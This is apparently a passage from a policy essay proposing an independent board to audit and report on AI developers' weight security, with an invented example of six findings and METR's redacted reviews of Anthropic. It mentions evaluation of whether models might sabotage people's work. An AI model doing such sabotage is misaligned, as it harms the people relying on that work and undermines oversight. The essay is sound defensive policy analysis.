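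Choosing who should take the operators' seats is harder. The Huawei board's terms of reference allowed up to four operators, although only BT and Vodafone sat. AI customers could do little to protect the weights, cloud companies would be judging their own security, and rival developers might learn each other's secrets. Insurers are perhaps the best candidates, because they might have to pay for the results of a theft and so would want an accurate verdict. The developer should also have a seat so that it can correct mistakes, but not the veto Huawei had over the choice of auditor or changes to the rules.

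The accord's signatories will presumably choose and pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues warn that this has caused recurring problems in other industries, because an auditor that wants to be hired again may soften its findings. They call for progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without making them depend directly on the company they audit. One option is for every large developer to pay a levy, in proportion to its revenue, into a fund that the board would spend. A developer could not then punish a critical report by cutting the inspectors' budget.

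The board's staff should choose the tests and carry out some of them without warning. The intelligence agency should be able to add tests but not cancel any, because it might cancel one to protect a weakness it wanted to exploit. No contract should limit what the inspectors may examine, as one apparently did for Huawei's inspectors in 2020.

### Other kinds of assessor

A commercial auditor would be the quickest to set up, and each of the six companies will have one soon. But Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says the accord does not define who counts as qualified or independent, or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the criticism is fair because two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

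Specialist firms would also struggle to avoid depending on a few large clients. In other fields, a common warning sign is a client that provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's fees. With so few frontier developers, a single client could easily exceed that share of a specialist firm's fees. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in a 2001 accounting scandal. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could set standards, inspect auditors' work and withdraw their accreditation. This resembles the Huawei board's supervision of the inspectors in Banbury.

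A government institute testing alone would be better protected from commercial pressure. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to evaluate early versions of models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before their public release, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Brundage and colleagues cite testing by this centre and by Britain's AI Security Institute as examples of deeper access than evaluators usually get. But access to a model is different from access to the systems that protect its weights. An institute also answers to ministers, who could keep its findings secret, and no outsider would have agreed to the text of anything it published.

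A non-profit evaluator such as METR can say things in public that a government might prefer to keep quiet. But non-profits depend on the developer's goodwill for access, and can lose that access if they are too critical. They would also struggle to learn what intelligence agencies know about state attacks.

A board could draw on all three by hiring commercial testers, taking advice on threats from an agency and giving a seat to someone from a non-profit. Readers would have better reason to believe a report that the developer, the government and independent experts all agreed on than one written by any of them alone. The drawback is time, because the Huawei board met for four years before it said it could give only limited assurance, and AI developers change their models and defences much faster than that. A government that wanted results sooner could begin by asking the accord's auditors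 to examine weight security in 2027, and set up a board to check their work while the first results came in.

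## What a board on weight security could publish

Even with enough access, staff and independence, a board would have to decide what to publish about defences still in use, because people trying to get past them would read its reports closely. The Huawei board mostly described how the company built its software and withheld exploitable detail. A board on weight security could do the same, but it could safely publish less, because it would be describing one company's defences at a handful of sites.

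### An invented developer with six findings

This example is invented. A developer with 2,500 employees has promised to reach SL3, the level on RAND's scale at which defences would likely stop cybercrime syndicates or insiders. The board's inspectors report six findings.

| Finding | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The developer listed 24 copies of its weights, and inspectors found three more | Publish after repair | Thieves would otherwise learn that there are forgotten copies to look for |
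| 150 employees (6 per cent) can read the weights | Publish only as a total | The public learns how many people it has to trust, but a breakdown by team would help a spy choose whom to approach |
| Staff took nine days to notice a simulated intrusion | Publish after repair | An attacker could plan around the figure |
| One component no longer gets security fixes from its supplier | Publish now, without its name | The public can hold the developer to a replacement date |
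| A contractor's account offers an open route to the weights | Withhold | Anyone who learned of it could use it |
| The developer has reached only SL2 | Publish now | The public learns that the developer has not kept its promise |

The board's first report would therefore contain the level, the 6 per cent and the unsupported component with its replacement date. A legislator could use these to ask why the developer had missed its target and why so many people needed access, but a thief would learn little from them about where to start.

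The board could add the extra copies to its public report a year later, once the developer had deleted or protected them. It would never describe the contractor's account, but could count it among the routes closed that year and report how long those routes had stayed open on average. If other developers might have made the same mistake, the board should warn them privately before publishing.

The detection time is harder to publish, because it would be useful to a thief as well as to the public. Copying the two terabytes of a trillion-weight model over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about four and a half hours, so anyone who read that detection took nine days would know that a thief could finish long before the developer noticed. The board would have to wait until a second test showed an improvement, say to 40 minutes, and then publish both figures.

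The board could publish most of these findings if it left out specifics or waited. Neither method works for the overall level of security, because it has no specifics to remove and a developer might need years to raise it.

### Whether a bad verdict would help a thief

If the board published a rating of "SL2", a foreign intelligence agency would learn that it could probably steal the weights. But the most capable agencies have presumably already formed their own view of the leading developers' security. Anthropic publicly admitted in August that its security fell short, and evidently thought the admission was worth the risk. A confidential verdict may also leak, as happened when the Financial Times obtained ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic from unnamed sources.

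Less capable attackers are more of a worry. A criminal group might first think of stealing a developer's weights after a board announced that the developer's defences fell short of SL3, whereas a verdict of SL4 would encourage hardly anyone. Publication is therefore riskiest when the verdict is worst, which is also when the public most needs to hear it. If the board published verdicts on six developers, a thief could also use them to pick the weakest.

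But publicity might get the weakness repaired sooner. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a thief has a 4 per cent chance per year of stealing the weights, and that the developer would take two years to repair the weakness if nobody outside knew about it. The total risk is about 8 per cent. If publication doubled the yearly chance but pressure from customers and legislators cut the repair time to six months, the total would be about 4 per cent. If the repair took a year, publication would not change the total risk, and if it took longer, publication would increase it.

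The Huawei case gives only weak evidence about which is more likely. Huawei and the operators replaced many of the circuit boards running an ageing operating system after the Oversight Board reported the problem publicly, but the NCSC and the operators were also pressing for this in private. Years of published criticism did not produce the wider change in engineering that the Oversight Board wanted. An AI developer has more customers who might leave than Huawei did, though few of them would lose much if its weights were stolen.

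A board could reduce the risk by giving developers a short time to make urgent repairs before it published their levels. It would have to delay every developer's level by the same period, perhaps 90 days, because if it delayed only the low levels, readers could infer that a missing level was a low one. It would then publish whether or not the repairs were finished. The delay would be long enough to close an open route or move a forgotten backup, but not to rebuild a data centre.

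### Small totals and old findings

The Huawei board could report "several hundred" vulnerabilities and issues without revealing much, because they were spread over dozens of products and several operators' networks. A total reveals much more when it covers only a few systems. If a board reported that one of a developer's five sites had a serious weakness, a thief who tried the sites in random order would need three attempts on average to find it, compared with about 100 if there were 200 sites.

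The board could combine several developers' figures. Six developers with five sites each would have 30 sites, and the average search would rise to between 15 and 16 attempts. But the public could no longer tell which company was at fault. If the board combined only two developers' figures, each company could work out the other's by subtracting its own from the total. Combined totals can show whether the industry is improving, but to hold a particular developer to its promises, the board has to publish something about that developer.

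Late publication could make the board's reports misleading. The Huawei reports came out months after the year they covered, which mattered little for a base station whose software the centre had already examined. A developer's defences may change completely in that time. If the board reported in September that 6 per cent of staff had access to the weights the previous December, readers might still rely on that figure even though the share had since doubled.

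A date beside each finding would help a little. The board could also publish a few figures every quarter, such as the share of staff with access, and keep the full report annual. If a developer's level fell sharply between reports, the board should publicly withdraw its earlier verdict after the same 90 days, though it would not need to explain why at once. Leaving the verdict in place would give the public an assurance that the board knew to be false.

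### How far the Huawei experience carries over

Britain published criticism of Huawei's equipment while it was still in service, and no known disaster followed. In 2020 the HCSEC Oversight Board named two products, the LTE eNodeB and the MA5800, in which inspectors had again found poor coding, and reported the critical flaws in fixed-access products. The NCSC wrote in the same report that, to the best of its knowledge, nobody had exploited the vulnerabilities in Britain.

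This is some evidence that a board can describe bad engineering without causing attacks. However, the NCSC could speak only about attacks it knew of, and it made the statement in the same report that disclosed the fixed-access flaws, before it could know what readers would do with the information. Huawei had also repaired those flaws in Britain before the board published them. The experience is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a board described a weakness that had not yet been repaired.

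British operators had further protection from the design of their networks, and they could repair or replace a device that someone had broken into. A developer can also put several defences around its weights, but it can't recover them once a thief has a copy. If a report had revealed too much and helped an attacker, the Huawei board could have published less the following year. For an AI board, that correction might come too late to protect the model whose weights were stolen.

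The theft of weights is permanent, which is a good reason to be stricter about withholding details of open routes, unlisted copies and detection times. It is a weaker reason to withhold the overall level of security, because a theft is just as permanent if it happens while a weakness stays secret and unrepaired. If publicity makes developers repair their defences faster, secrecy could make theft more likely.

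### Who controls the redactions

Even if a board drew these lines sensibly, someone else might have the power to move them. The clearest recent example, on a different subject, is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how METR received test scores for unreleased models, internal measurements of training, and time with researchers between 12 August and 29 October. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

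Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

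Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a plausible reason for the redactions. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, and METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa reports. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them if METR could not have published otherwise.

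The arrangement did let METR correct the company. Anthropic's public report in August described a large speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A reader with only the public version could not have made that correction with any confidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

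Earlier reviews followed a similar pattern. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument that its models were very unlikely to sabotage people's work in ways that led to catastrophe. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a later, similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and recorded that it had read five passages missing from the public version. In May, METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One problem, in METR's view, was that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

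So a company's power to redact did not stop an evaluator from publishing unwelcome conclusions. But these reviews all come from one evaluator working with one company, which had invited the scrutiny. None of them shows how a developer would respond to a finding that its weights were easy to steal.

A developer would have mixed motives for withholding a bad finding about its weight security. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything: some information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. Nearly every finding about weight security could help a malicious actor to some degree, and nearly every bad one would also embarrass the developer. If the developer controlled the redactions, outsiders could not tell which concern had led to them.

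Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Companies could then learn from each other's safety practices, outside scientists could join the discussion, and everyone could see which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly. She was writing about the risk of losing control of AI, and accepted that redactions would make complete openness impossible. Her argument about companies learning from each other is weaker for weight security, because a description detailed enough for a rival to copy a defence might also help a thief get round it. Her argument about judging the evaluators still applies, because outsiders could not tell whether a board that published only its verdicts had become too friendly with the developers.

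The board should therefore control the redactions. The developer could propose them, with a reason for each, and an intelligence agency could advise on what a thief would find useful, but the independent chair would decide. If the developer's reason was commercial, the board could leave out the detail but not the conclusion based on it. The Huawei board similarly considered the company's objections without being bound by them, but it never disclosed which ones it had accepted.

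Developers might share less with a board that could overrule them on what to publish. METR got unusually deep access partly because Anthropic could remove what it wanted from the text. A board that relied on developers' goodwill would probably have to accept similar terms. This is another reason to set the board up by law, with a right of access that doesn't depend on such terms.

### Rules that would make suppression visible

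A law could make it much harder for a government to stop an AI board's reports as quietly as Britain stopped the Huawei ones.

The first protection would be a fixed publication date. The Huawei reports came out in months ranging from March to September, so when no report appeared in the summer of 2022, an outsider could easily have assumed it was late. If the law required a report by 31 March each year, a missing report would be obvious on 1 April. The chair, rather than a minister, should release the report. A minister could have the power to block it for a limited period by written order, but would have to publish the order.

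The board should also give a reason for each omission. It could use wording similar to that in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This is more informative than the Huawei board's statement that it needed no confidential annex, because readers learn whether the missing material affected the result.

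Applied strictly, though, this rule would defeat its purpose, because a board that said it had withheld a finding about a route to the weights that was still open would reveal that the route existed. The board would need an exception for findings that attackers could exploit just by knowing they exist. It could leave out any mention of them while the weakness lasted, then account for them in a later report and give the date on which it had withheld them. Every report should carry the same notice that such findings may exist, so that readers could infer nothing from the notice.

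Under this exception, a developer could keep a finding secret simply by never completing the repair. Each omission should therefore expire after a year unless the board votes to renew it, and a legislative committee should receive notice of every renewal.

That committee should be entitled to the full version of the report. Without such a right, a company can withhold information from it, as Anthropic did from a British committee this week. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about METR's assessment. White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that the missing information was too sensitive to give to the committee. She accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic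 was still assessing.

Byrne replied the same day in a letter also headed *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He recognised the case for not publishing commercial secrets but argued that Anthropic could still show them to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for the unredacted report by 11 December. His argument is sound, because Anthropic's stated worry was that rivals would learn its methods, and they would not learn them from a committee that kept the document secure. In America, Mowshowitz has suggested that Congress should want to see the full report too, and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic.

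For weight security, however, every additional copy of the full report is another copy that could be stolen. Attackers already target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models from it in March, and that in May others had probed its systems and tried to get internal data through a part it had exposed by accident. It believed that they had obtained nothing sensitive. A legislature is probably easier to break into than a developer, so members should read the report in a secure room and take no copies. They would need to know what an open route led to, how long it had been open and when the developer expected to close it, but not the technical steps for using it. In Britain, the Intelligence and Security Committee would be better suited to this than an ordinary committee because it already handles classified material.

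Finally, members of the board should be able to dissent in public. The Huawei board's terms of reference set out no such right. On an AI board, any member who thought the verdict was too lenient, or the board was hiding a danger, could attach a short statement to the report. The chair could remove exploitable detail from the statement but nothing else. The developer's member would probably use this right to complain about harsh verdicts, and readers could judge those complaints.

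A report can disclose disagreement and still be credible. METR disclosed that its team was not unanimous about the speed of Anthropic's progress, and that it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as three times the earlier rate. Readers learned more from that than they would have from a single agreed number. A right to dissent would also make unanimous reports more persuasive, because readers would know that each member had been free to object.

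A government determined to silence the board could still repeal the law, cut the budget or appoint a compliant chair. Repeal would require a public vote, but cuts and appointments are easier to make quietly, so the law would also need to protect the board's funding and the chair's fixed term.
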